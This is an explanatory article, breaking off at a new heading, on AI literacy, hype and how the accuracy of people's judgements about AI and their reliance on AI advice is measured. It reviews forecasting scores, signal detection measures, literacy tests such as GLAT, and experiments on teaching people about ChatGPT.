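# AI literacy, AI hype and the accuracy of judgements about AI progress

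## What counts as good judgement about AI, and how it is scored

AI literacy is knowledge of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems work, what they can do and where they fail. Hype is a claim about AI that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. A practical question is whether people who know more about AI also judge it more accurately, whether they are reading a company's announcement or deciding whether to use an AI system's answer.

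A judgement about AI usually starts with evidence, such as a person's own use of a system, a test result or an announcement. From this the person forms a belief about capability, meaning what the system can do and how reliably. The person then bases a forecast or a decision on that belief.

Suppose a company announces that its new model solved 90% of the problems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score AI systems. An office manager reads the headline, concludes that the model can do the firm's bookkeeping, buys it, and predicts that the accounts department will be gone in three years. Each step can fail separately. The score may depend heavily on the harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and attempts during the test. The score may be sound, but the problems may be nothing like bookkeeping. Or the model may do the bookkeeping very well, but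 the firm may still take ten years to reorganise around it.

Technical knowledge is most directly relevant to interpreting the score and working out what it implies about other tasks. It less clearly helps with the three-year prediction, where knowing how firms adopt software might matter more than knowing how a neural network learns.

The manager could also have made the opposite mistake of dismissing the model as a toy and missing a tool that would have done half the work. A fair measure of judgement has to count unfounded dismissal as well as hype. The words "at the time" in the definition mean that an announcement made without evidence was still hype even if a later model does what it claimed. A careful claim can also turn out false without having been hype.

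### Who is judging

A test with right answers can show how much someone knows about AI. Self-assessed AI literacy is how much people say they know, which can differ from how much they do know. According to the preprint *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), many researchers also treat knowing when to defer to a system and when to override it as a core part of AI literacy. That is reasonable for a school curriculum, but in research it makes the claim that "literate people rely on AI more sensibly" partly true by definition. If literacy means only knowledge about AI, an experiment could show the claim to be false.

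A non-expert is someone who neither builds nor studies AI professionally, so a surgeon or a judge is a non-expert about AI. "Expert" is used more loosely in practice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly forecasting questions. They include top-cited AI scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies, but also prominent economists and policy specialists, some of whom a stricter definition might leave out. The broad definition may not matter much for this panel, since its organisers found no systematic differences between these groups' forecasts, though the groups could agree and still be wrong.

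Superforecasters qualify through their forecasting record and don't need any knowledge of AI. Most of those on the panel finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. The questions in both were mostly geopolitical. Researchers like to compare superforecasters with AI experts because doing so roughly tests forecasting skill against knowledge of the subject.

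### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will pass a professional exam by December. One says 0.7 and the other 0.2. If the system passes, the first forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the second (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it fails, they score 0.49 and 0.04. One question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, since someone who says 0.7 expects the event not to happen three times in ten. Average scores over many questions are better evidence.

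Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. If an event has probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

A good average score requires both calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events a forecaster calls 70% likely should occur. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.5 has perfect calibration and scores 0.25. Another forecaster gives 0.8 to five of the events, four of which happen, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which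 happens. This forecaster also has perfect calibration but gets a better score, 0.16, entirely because of higher resolution.

In an experiment reported in the preprint on calibration, one group became better calibrated without gaining more accuracy than the others. Three hundred novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer, before and after seeing predictions from a neural network that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the network's predictions as cautious probabilities, another as confident probabilities, and the rest as plain labels. When they were later tested without the network, only the group that had seen cautious probabilities had become better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. All three groups became more accurate at classifying the cells by similar amounts, around three percentage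 points. The better-calibrated group seems mainly to have learned to be less sure of itself. Someone could likewise improve their forecasts about AI by hedging more, without learning anything about AI.

Timeline forecasts, which give a probability or a date for AI reaching a stated level of capability, are harder to score, and a date means little without a definition of that level. The level that attracts most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work, but each survey defines it more precisely in its own way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey of the same expert panel. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least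 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article instead describes it as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticises the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict, because it requires robotics, and too lax, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

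The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, so nobody can score it yet. Waiting won't fully solve the problem, because a median date amounts to a forecast of 0.5 that the event will happen by then, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not it does. The date was also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and named 2050 on the assumption that they would. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though medians don't combine exactly. If AGI arrived in 2035, that would not refute the median expert, who put a 25% chance on its arriving by 2039.

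So researchers judge accuracy on questions that can be answered sooner. In the spring 2026 survey, panelists predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, at 80% success on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. These predictions can be checked within months against a published measure.

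So far, the data give little support for assuming that someone who was right about this year's benchmarks is probably right about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, 38 of which have been resolved. Forecasters' accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100. This is weak evidence about AI timelines in particular, because the 38 questions covered hydrogen prices and carbon capture as well as AI benchmarks, and the long-range estimates were of risk, not of when AGI will arrive.

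### Telling sound claims from overstated ones

Most people never state a probability about AI. They read a claim and believe it or don't. To score that, a researcher needs both sound and overstated claims, and has to look at what a person does with each kind. Call the share of sound claims that a reader believes H, for hits, and the share of overstated claims that the same reader believes F, for false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for separating ability from bias, combines them as

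d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 0.5 becomes zero, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. The picture behind the formula is that every claim leaves an impression of plausibility, and sound claims leave a somewhat stronger one on average. The reader accepts whatever lies above some threshold. The distance between the two averages is d′, in standard deviations, and it measures discrimination, the ability to give different answers to true and false cases.

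A trusting reader who believes 80% of sound claims and 40% of overstated ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09. A much warier reader who believes 40% of the sound claims and 10% of the overstated ones has a d′ of −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.03. They are almost equally good at telling the claims apart, though the trusting reader believes twice as many of the sound claims and four times as many of the overstated ones.

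The trusting reader and the wary reader differ in their threshold, c. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) computes it as c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)], where higher values mean a stronger tendency to reject. The trusting reader's threshold is −0.29 and the wary reader's is +0.77.

Plain accuracy would hide all this, because it depends on the mix of claims. Someone who doubts everything will seem to have good judgement when most claims are inflated. If 50 out of 100 claims are sound, the trusting reader judges 70 correctly and the wary reader 65. If only 10 are sound, the trusting reader gets 62 right and the wary reader 85. If 90 are sound, the trusting reader gets 78 right and the wary reader 45.

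Counting only false beliefs is also misleading. In Hubeny and colleagues' study of political headlines, 274 Americans believed, on average, 28% of the false headlines and 46% of the true ones. In their study of statements about COVID-19 vaccines, a mostly British sample believed 24% of the false statements and 66% of the true ones. The political group was less able to tell true from false, but this would barely show in a count of false beliefs.

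There is decent evidence that discrimination and threshold are separate in people as well as in the algebra. Among the political participants, scores on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer correlated at 0.30 with d′ and hardly at all (0.02) with the threshold, and the correlation with d′ also appeared in the vaccine study. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurried participants got 69.6% of headlines right, compared with 72.7% for the rest, but did not become generally more believing or more doubting.

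The threshold can also shift with the claim. Hubeny and colleagues found that people set a lower threshold for headlines that suited their politics, and the average difference between the thresholds was larger than the average threshold itself. Participants in these studies did not judge claims about AI, but enthusiasts and detractors of AI may well set a lower threshold for news they welcome.

Teaching people to doubt is therefore a risky way to improve their judgement. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, explained common persuasion techniques to language models, which then rated news claims as simulated survey respondents. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowered its belief ratings for true claims but not for false ones, which halved its discernment, the difference between its ratings of true and false claims. When the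 researchers added a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false, discernment rose to more than twice its original level. Among 749 human participants, the explanation and reminder together left belief in true claims unchanged but did not significantly improve average discernment. A secondary measure, the chance that a person ranks a true claim above a false one, did rise from 76% to 80%, though only just significantly, so whether a study detects an effect this small can depend on which measure the researchers choose.

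*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, but they were somewhat better at recognising false items as false than true items as true. They therefore erred towards scepticism, whereas commentators may worry more about gullibility. It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI, because the false items had all failed a fact-check, while hype tends to exaggerate a real result. Somebody has to decide where the exaggeration starts before anyone can compute H or F.

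### Taking advice from an AI system

People can also misjudge an AI system's answer to a question in two ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a clerk may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

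| What the person meets | Accepts it | Rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claim about AI | Hit | Miss (dismissing what is real) |
| Overstated claim about AI | False alarm (believing hype) | Correct rejection |
| Correct advice from AI | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong advice from AI | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Many experiments record how often people switch to an AI system's answer, or how far they move towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these figures describe how people rely on a system but don't show whether they should have. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice, so the informative cases are those where the two differ.

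*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gathered ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI system disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Treating those as H = 0.34 and F = 0.20 gives a d′ of only about 0.43 and a threshold of about +0.63, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad and leaned heavily towards refusing it. The system disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People therefore made the wrong decision through under-reliance in roughly 14% of all cases and through over-reliance in under 3%. Most of these systems only labelled an image, a review or a case file, and a chatbot that argues for its answer in fluent prose might well lead to more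 over-reliance.

The right threshold depends on how good the system is. In one of the ten datasets, where the task was to pick out fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own, close to chance, and the system was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues compared taking advice with having a person and the system judge separately and a second person settle any disagreement. Separate judging gave more accurate decisions on the hotel reviews, but according to their model, people receiving advice could have matched or beaten it by taking more of the advice, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. This suggests that AI literacy could help in two ways. Knowing how reliable a system is overall could help people set a sensible threshold, and knowing where it tends to fail could help them catch particular wrong answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring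 AI Reliance* (2024) divides the losses similarly, into those from relying too much or too little on the AI overall and those from failing to distinguish the cases where the AI does better from those where the human does.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as "over-reliance". Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, reserves the term for following a system despite evidence that it is unreliable or otherwise unfit. If a doctor follows a system that is right on 95 scans in 100 and accepts one of its five wrong answers, the doctor has over-relied by Raees and Papangelis's definition but may have done nothing wrong by Irlenbusch's. Experimenters can count errors case by case because they know the right answers, but such a count will always include some bad luck, so even a very well-informed person will not score zero.

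Knowledge of the task itself may protect people less than one would hope. In the experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received a recommendation from an AI system were about as accurate overall as people in the other conditions, but they needed less evidence before deciding. Domain experts also showed this shift.

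## What AI literacy tests measure, and how scores relate to using and trusting AI

Researchers need to measure knowledge about AI to find out whether it improves judgement, and most have done so by asking people how much they know. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 13 questionnaires in which people rate their own AI literacy and only three tests with right answers. Several more tests have appeared since, and their results often differ from people's self-ratings.

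### Building a test

Researchers at Monash University in Australia created the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) to measure what university students know about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound. They read 19 documents from journals, public bodies and AI companies, listed 25 concepts, and wrote 25 multiple-choice questions to cover them. One question asks what a "token" is in a language model (a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word). Another describes an AI-written summary of a research paper and asks what the student should do next (check it against the paper). Others deal with copyright, privacy and bias.

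Two hundred students tried the questions, and Jin and colleagues dropped five on which high scorers did little better than low scorers. They gave the remaining 20 to another 355 students and fitted a standard model of test answers:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, in standard deviations from the average, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates students on either side of that difficulty. If b is 0 and a is 1, an average student has a 50% chance of answering correctly and a student one standard deviation above average has a 73% chance. If a is 2, the better student's chance rises to 88%.

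The model fitted well, and the questions were consistent enough to justify a single score (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency, was 0.80). But the test is most precise for students about 0.8 standard deviations below the average, which suits a university that wants to find students who need help. GLAT is a poor way to study whether deep technical knowledge improves judgement, because it distinguishes poorly between people at the top of the range, who might include both a keen student and a machine-learning engineer.

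The most technical question is about how a large language model works. The correct answer is that it generates text by predicting the next word from the words before it. Only 27% of the first 200 students chose this from the four options, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while 90% knew that generative AI is good at producing human-like text. So a student can get a respectable score without knowing the main fact about how a chatbot produces its answers.

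Some of the questions are also out of date. The expected answer to one is that a language model is unlikely to give an accurate real-time summary of the latest financial trends, because its training data stop at some date. That is right for a model on its own, but chatbots now commonly search the web. Students get a mark on another GLAT question for knowing that retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read, supplies it with up-to-date information. A student who has seen a chatbot look up today's share prices might reasonably choose the answer marked wrong.

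The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) measures AI literacy more broadly, with generative AI as one part, and has a short version. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used two tests of their own in research on consumers. For the first, they wrote 47 questions, asked data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT to find faults in them, and kept 25. Some are about AI, such as what a deepfake is or what training data are for. Others are about digital life in general, such as where data in "the cloud" are stored (a large server farm) or who may not see a patient's records under an American privacy law (the patient's employer).

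For the second test, Tully and colleagues gave two chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, a published list of 17 AI competencies and had them write a question for each. Several of the questions are very easy. In one, test-takers choose which of four things does not use AI (a basic calculator), and in another, which of four things is an unlikely future use of AI (time travel). A high score on either test probably reflects general familiarity with digital technology as much as understanding of AI.

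### What new students know

In 2025, Auburn University and James Madison University gave GLAT to their incoming students. Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, report that 3,709 students at Auburn got 63% of the questions right on average, and 3,037 at James Madison got 54%. On the question about predicting the next word, 27% of answers were again correct.

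These averages include lucky guesses. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), another study that used GLAT, corrected for them. The usual correction for questions with four options subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so someone who guesses every answer, and gets 5 of the 20 right on average, scores zero on average. This correction would reduce the two universities' combined average from 11.8 out of 20 to about 9.

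Finney and colleagues call the scores low, though GLAT has no pass mark to compare them with. The students also took the test at home, unsupervised, and knew the result would not affect their grades, so some wrong answers may reflect boredom.

Students who planned to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored less than half a point higher than other students at each university. This is probably weak evidence about the value of technical education, since they had not yet started their courses. Finney and colleagues describe an earlier German study by Hornberger and colleagues, in which students who had taken AI courses or studied computing did clearly better than others on a test of general AI knowledge.

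How often students used AI for academic work had almost no relation to their scores (a correlation of −0.04), except that those who said they "always" relied on it averaged only 6.9 out of 20. Finney and colleagues conclude that students with lower AI literacy were more likely to overuse AI. The evidence for this is thin, because only 61 of the 6,746 students were in the "always" group and their average was not far above the 5 that guessing would produce. A student who clicked through the test without reading it could easily have ended up in that group by accident.

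### Knowledge and confidence

A self-rating scale asks people how strongly they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they can use generative AI skilfully in their daily work. Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students’ GenAI Literacy*, gave 212 new engineering students at the University of Louisville 10 such statements and 11 questions from GLAT. The correlation between the two scores was 0.07.

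Students' self-ratings had little to do with their scores even after correcting for measurement noise, which is high in short tests and can hide a real correlation. The reliability of the 11 questions was only 0.53, and that of the self-ratings was 0.77, so even two perfectly related traits would show a correlation of only √(0.53 × 0.77), or about 0.64. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.07 by 0.64 gives an estimate of 0.11 for the correlation without the noise.

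Students with more experience of generative AI gave themselves higher ratings than the others did (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but got fewer questions right (55% against 60%). Das and colleagues suggest that experience may build confidence faster than knowledge. But the difference in scores is only about half a question out of 11, and one of the 11 was the question about financial trends. Das and colleagues had reworded it to ask about generative AI tools in general, many of which can search the web, so the expected answer was even harder to defend. Experienced users were the most likely to know that many tools can search the web, so this question might account for part of the difference.

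Das and colleagues also raise the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves, but their data can't really test it. Average agreement of 0.64 with a list of statements and an average of 58% correct answers are in different units, so we can't tell whether the first is too high for the second. Most of the statements were also about skill in using AI, while many of the questions were about facts, and someone can use AI well without knowing those facts.

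Jin and colleagues asked which kind of measure better predicts how well people work with AI. They had 83 students with backgrounds in medicine, nursing and healthcare take GLAT, rate their own skill with ChatGPT, and take a short chart-reading test. The students then studied three charts of nurses' movements and conversations during a training exercise, wrote 100 words about them and answered six questions. Finally, they repeated the task with new data and help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

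With the other measures held constant, students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better on the task with the chatbot (p = 0.040). Students who rated their own skill one standard deviation higher did 0.16 standard deviations worse, but this result was not significant (p = 0.118). This is fair evidence that a test predicts performance better than a self-rating does. It is much weaker evidence about how much AI literacy matters, because with only 83 students the true GLAT figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.43. Skill at reading charts was a stronger predictor, at 0.32.

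General ability might also explain some of the GLAT result, since more able students may both know more about AI and perform better with a chatbot. The students' scores without the chatbot offer a check on this, but probably a weak one, because they came from one short exercise and hardly predicted performance with the chatbot (0.10).

### Overestimating one's own score

A more direct way to detect overconfidence is to have people do a task, ask them how many answers they got right, and compare that estimate with their score. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) did this with 246 people in the United States. Each person answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT open beside them, and had to message it at least once per problem.

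On average they got about 13 right, roughly three more than people in an earlier study who had solved the same problems without AI. But they overestimated their scores by about four. A second study, with 452 people, added payments for accurate self-assessment and a separate group who worked without AI. The results followed the same pattern. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves the most on these problems, but that difference between weak and strong performers disappeared when people used ChatGPT.

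Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. The study measured literacy with the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL), a set of 31 items on which people rate their own abilities and which have no right answers. The result therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges of their work with it. It shows that people who rate their understanding of AI generously also rate their logic generously, which is much less surprising.

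Participants also filled in the scale after the reasoning problems, so those who believed they had just done well with ChatGPT may have rated their AI skills more highly. This explanation is about as plausible as Fernandes and colleagues' claim that technical knowledge increased confidence.

People who score well on a test like GLAT might be better or worse than average at estimating their own results. The Louisville figures give little reason to expect tested knowledge to predict the accuracy of these estimates in the same way as self-rated knowledge. Repeating the experiment with GLAT in place of SNAIL would be a simple way to find out.

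The general overestimation doesn't depend on the literacy scale and seems the more solid finding. Some of it may come from accepting ChatGPT's answers too readily. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from Aalto University, where several of the researchers are based, warns that stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise.

### Who wants to use AI

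In most of their seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were less keen on it. When they asked 301 people online, 64% predicted the opposite, and 36 executives at a European insurance company all said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy. The correlations below follow from the regression results that Tully and colleagues report.

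| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness to use AI | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI products or companies | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 American undergraduates | Using a chatbot for four writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 people online | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
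| 5 | 1,000 people online | The same four statements as in Study 1 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 people online | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preferring AI to a human for ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the tasks |

The comparison of countries has the largest correlation but is probably the least informative. Its measure of literacy was an index of national AI "talent", which combines job titles, programming activity and coursework. The index mostly measures how many specialists a country has, whereas the answers about AI products came from ordinary adults in a poll at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Countries with many specialists also tend to be rich and well educated. When Tully and colleagues controlled for the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, the estimated effect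 shrank by about two fifths but remained significant.

One of the poll's four statements was that AI products would profoundly change the respondent's daily life within three to five years. People who agreed were making a forecast, and it may have been a good one, so a country that scores high on "willingness" is not necessarily more gullible.

In the student study, willingness to use the chatbot was rated on a five-point scale, from not using it at all to handing in its work unedited. Students who got five more questions right on the 25-question test scored about a quarter of a point lower on average (0.05 points per question). This may be because students who know more about AI distrust its essays. Another possible explanation is that good students prefer to write their own essays and do better on any test.

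Study 3 addressed this second possibility by adding a general-knowledge quiz on history, biology, geography and literature. Scores on the quiz and the AI test correlated at 0.51, so much of what the AI test measured was not specific to AI. But people with higher AI literacy still reported using AI tools less when general knowledge, gender, desire for independence and readiness to adopt new technology were held constant. This is the paper's best evidence that lower use is linked to knowledge of AI in particular.

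### The appeal of magic

Tully and colleagues think that AI is more attractive to people who find it magical. People may be amazed that a program can predict whether a joke is funny if they don't know how it does so, and amazement makes them want to use it. Knowing about pattern-matching makes the ability less impressive. In Study 4, people with lower AI literacy scores agreed more with statements describing AI as magical, for example that it seems like wizardry. In Study 5, people with lower scores also reported more awe.

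The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between AI literacy and willingness to use AI is explained by seeing AI as magical. This method multiplies the slope relating perceived magic to literacy by the slope relating willingness to perceived magic among people of equal literacy. In Study 4, the product was between −0.03 and −0.01, and the total effect of literacy was −0.10. Seeing AI as magical would therefore account for about a fifth of the link, so most of it must have another explanation. The method also assumes that finding AI magical makes people want to use it, but people who already like AI may be more willing to call it magical.

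In one supplementary experiment, the researchers tried to change how magical AI seemed by having 1,032 people read about AI-generated music. Some read that it was enchanting and awe-inspiring, and others that it was efficient and precise. Both groups were about equally willing to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. The link between AI literacy and willingness looked slightly stronger in the group that read the enchanting description, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.38).

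Comparisons between tasks support the theory better. In Study 6, the preference for AI among people with lower AI literacy was weaker for tasks that seemed objective or didn't seem to need human qualities. Study 7 tested this with pairs of tasks from the same field. In journalism, for example, some participants considered having AI write an opinionated editorial, while others considered having it check facts and verify sources. In healthcare, the tasks were counselling dying patients and analysing test results. People with higher AI literacy were again less willing to use AI for the tasks that seemed to need human qualities, but they were more willing to use it for the others.

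So people with higher literacy distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of task. But these studies separate tasks that people think of as human from tasks that they don't, and AI may not be better at the second kind, so a sharper distinction may not mean better judgement of what AI does well. People with higher literacy favoured AI for checking facts and verifying sources, yet students earn a mark on GLAT for knowing that they should cross-check what a language model tells them. Opinion pieces were in the other group, though language models easily produce fluent ones.

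Random answering might also explain these results. People who answer a survey at random do badly on the literacy test, and their answers on every other scale average near the midpoint. Average usage in Study 3 was only about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so random answers, which would average 3, would make low scorers look like heavy users of AI. Random answers could even produce the reversal in Study 7, if attentive people tended to prefer humans for the editorial and AI for the fact-checking.

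Tully and colleagues screened respondents with attention checks. Carelessness should have lowered scores on the general-knowledge quiz in Study 3 as much as on the AI test, and the link remained when they controlled for quiz scores. So carelessness probably exaggerated the link rather than created it.

### Willingness and accuracy

Overestimating AI's abilities does not seem to explain why people with low AI literacy want to use it. In Study 5, participants rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane, and those with higher literacy gave higher ratings. In a follow-up to Study 6, 203 people rated AI's ability at 26 tasks, and their ratings were not significantly related to literacy (p = 0.53). Tully and colleagues write that people with higher literacy generally see AI as more capable, which is a slightly stronger claim than these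 two results support.

People with lower literacy were also more afraid of AI's effect on humanity, and in another follow-up they considered it less ethical to use, but they were still keener to use it. This complicates the idea that people form a belief about what AI can do and then act on it. A company could win over such customers without misleading them about its product's abilities, and correcting their beliefs about those abilities might not change their behaviour.

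Nobody compared the capability ratings with what AI systems could do. The more literate participants' higher ratings might have been more accurate, or those participants might have believed more of the hype. To tell which, a researcher would need tasks with known results, some where AI does well and some where it fails.

The evidence on experience is just as hard to interpret. Tully and colleagues found that people who used AI tools more scored lower, Das and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction, and Finney and colleagues found practically none. But they counted different kinds of use. Tully and colleagues included sleep-tracking apps and website-design tools, while Finney and colleagues asked only about academic work. None found that frequent users scored higher, which counts somewhat against the idea that people will pick up AI literacy by using AI. Frequent users may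 still learn things that these tests don't cover, such as which of their own tasks a chatbot tends to get wrong.

Surveys taken at one moment also can't show what causes what. Knowing how AI works may make people wary of it, or people who are already wary may read more about it. Randomised trials, in which some people are taught about AI and others aren't, are a better way to separate these two explanations.

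Even if studies firmly established that knowledge of AI affects willingness to use it, they would not show whether that knowledge leads to better decisions. None of the seven studies gave participants an AI system's answer that might be wrong and recorded whether they accepted it. Jin and colleagues came closer, because their students worked with a real chatbot on a task with right answers, but they recorded overall scores, not which advice the students accepted. Willingness to use AI is closer to the threshold described earlier than to discrimination. So even if higher literacy makes people more reluctant to accept AI advice, whether that helps them depends on how good the system is.

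## Whether teaching people about AI improves their decisions

The choice of outcome matters a lot, even in a randomised trial of teaching. A lesson that makes people reject more AI advice, both correct and incorrect, will reduce the number of wrong answers they accept, and a researcher who counts only those will call it a success. Irlenbusch similarly argues that more transparency improves reliance only when people can use the information, such as to tell reliable systems from unreliable ones.

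### A short text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a very short lesson on 36 pupils in their last year of secondary school in Estonia. Seventeen pupils read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction and then the lesson, which covered how ChatGPT works, its main limitations and risks, and how to write prompts and use it sensibly. The lesson included screenshots of ChatGPT making mistakes. Pupils took 4.3 minutes on average to read the full text and 0.9 minutes to read the introduction, so the lesson lasted about three and a half minutes.

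All the pupils then tried eight puzzles from a maths competition for younger children. Under each puzzle they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. In one wrong answer, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams. Pupils said whether they would use the answer, and those who said no picked one of four alternatives.

The pupils who had read the full lesson accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group. That difference was not significant (p = 0.24, apparently from a one-sided test). But the lesson group rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the control group, a difference that was significant (p = 0.025) and fairly large, at 0.78 standard deviations.

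If we count accepted right answers as hits and accepted wrong answers as false alarms, the control group's averages give a d′ of about 0.73 and a threshold of −0.51, and the taught group's give 0.37 and −0.15. So the lesson seems to have made pupils more inclined to refuse ChatGPT's help but no better at telling when to refuse it. The taught group's lower d′ could easily be due to chance in such a small sample, but there is no sign that the lesson raised it.

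General distrust seems a better explanation of the result than Puppart and Aru allow, though their data can't establish it. They are reluctant to accept it because distrust should also have made pupils accept fewer wrong answers. But pupils did accept fewer, by seven percentage points, and with 36 pupils the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. A fall of 18 points, as large as the one for right answers, is well within that range.

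The design of the experiment may also have exaggerated the harm. Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the alternatives, so a pupil who rejected a right answer could no longer get the puzzle right. A pupil who had just read about using ChatGPT wisely might have rejected its answer to work the puzzle out independently, then found that their own answer wasn't on the list. At home, that pupil would have reached the same answer as ChatGPT and lost only a few minutes.

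Rejecting ChatGPT's wrong answers helped the pupils surprisingly little, since doubting it is much more useful to someone who can do the maths. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the right alternative 22 times, when guessing would have given about 17. At that success rate, the lesson lost each pupil roughly 0.7 of a puzzle through rejected right answers and gained them about 0.1 through rejected wrong ones.

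Pupils who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), and Puppart and Aru conclude that fast thinking contributes to over-reliance. But pupils who spent longer on its right answers rejected more of them (0.35), so slower pupils seem to have been more sceptical in general. They may also have taken longer because they were trying to solve the puzzles themselves.

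We also don't know how much the pupils learned, because Puppart and Aru asked them how well informed they felt instead of testing them. The taught group felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. The pupils may have known about those already. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils for reading the intervention text in under 30 seconds, which may have removed careless readers from only one of the groups.

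Some earlier texts worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short warning that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, and a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Chiang and Yin's warning may also have worked better because it gave people a clue about when to doubt the system, which a general warning that it makes mistakes would not do.

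### Playing the part of a language model

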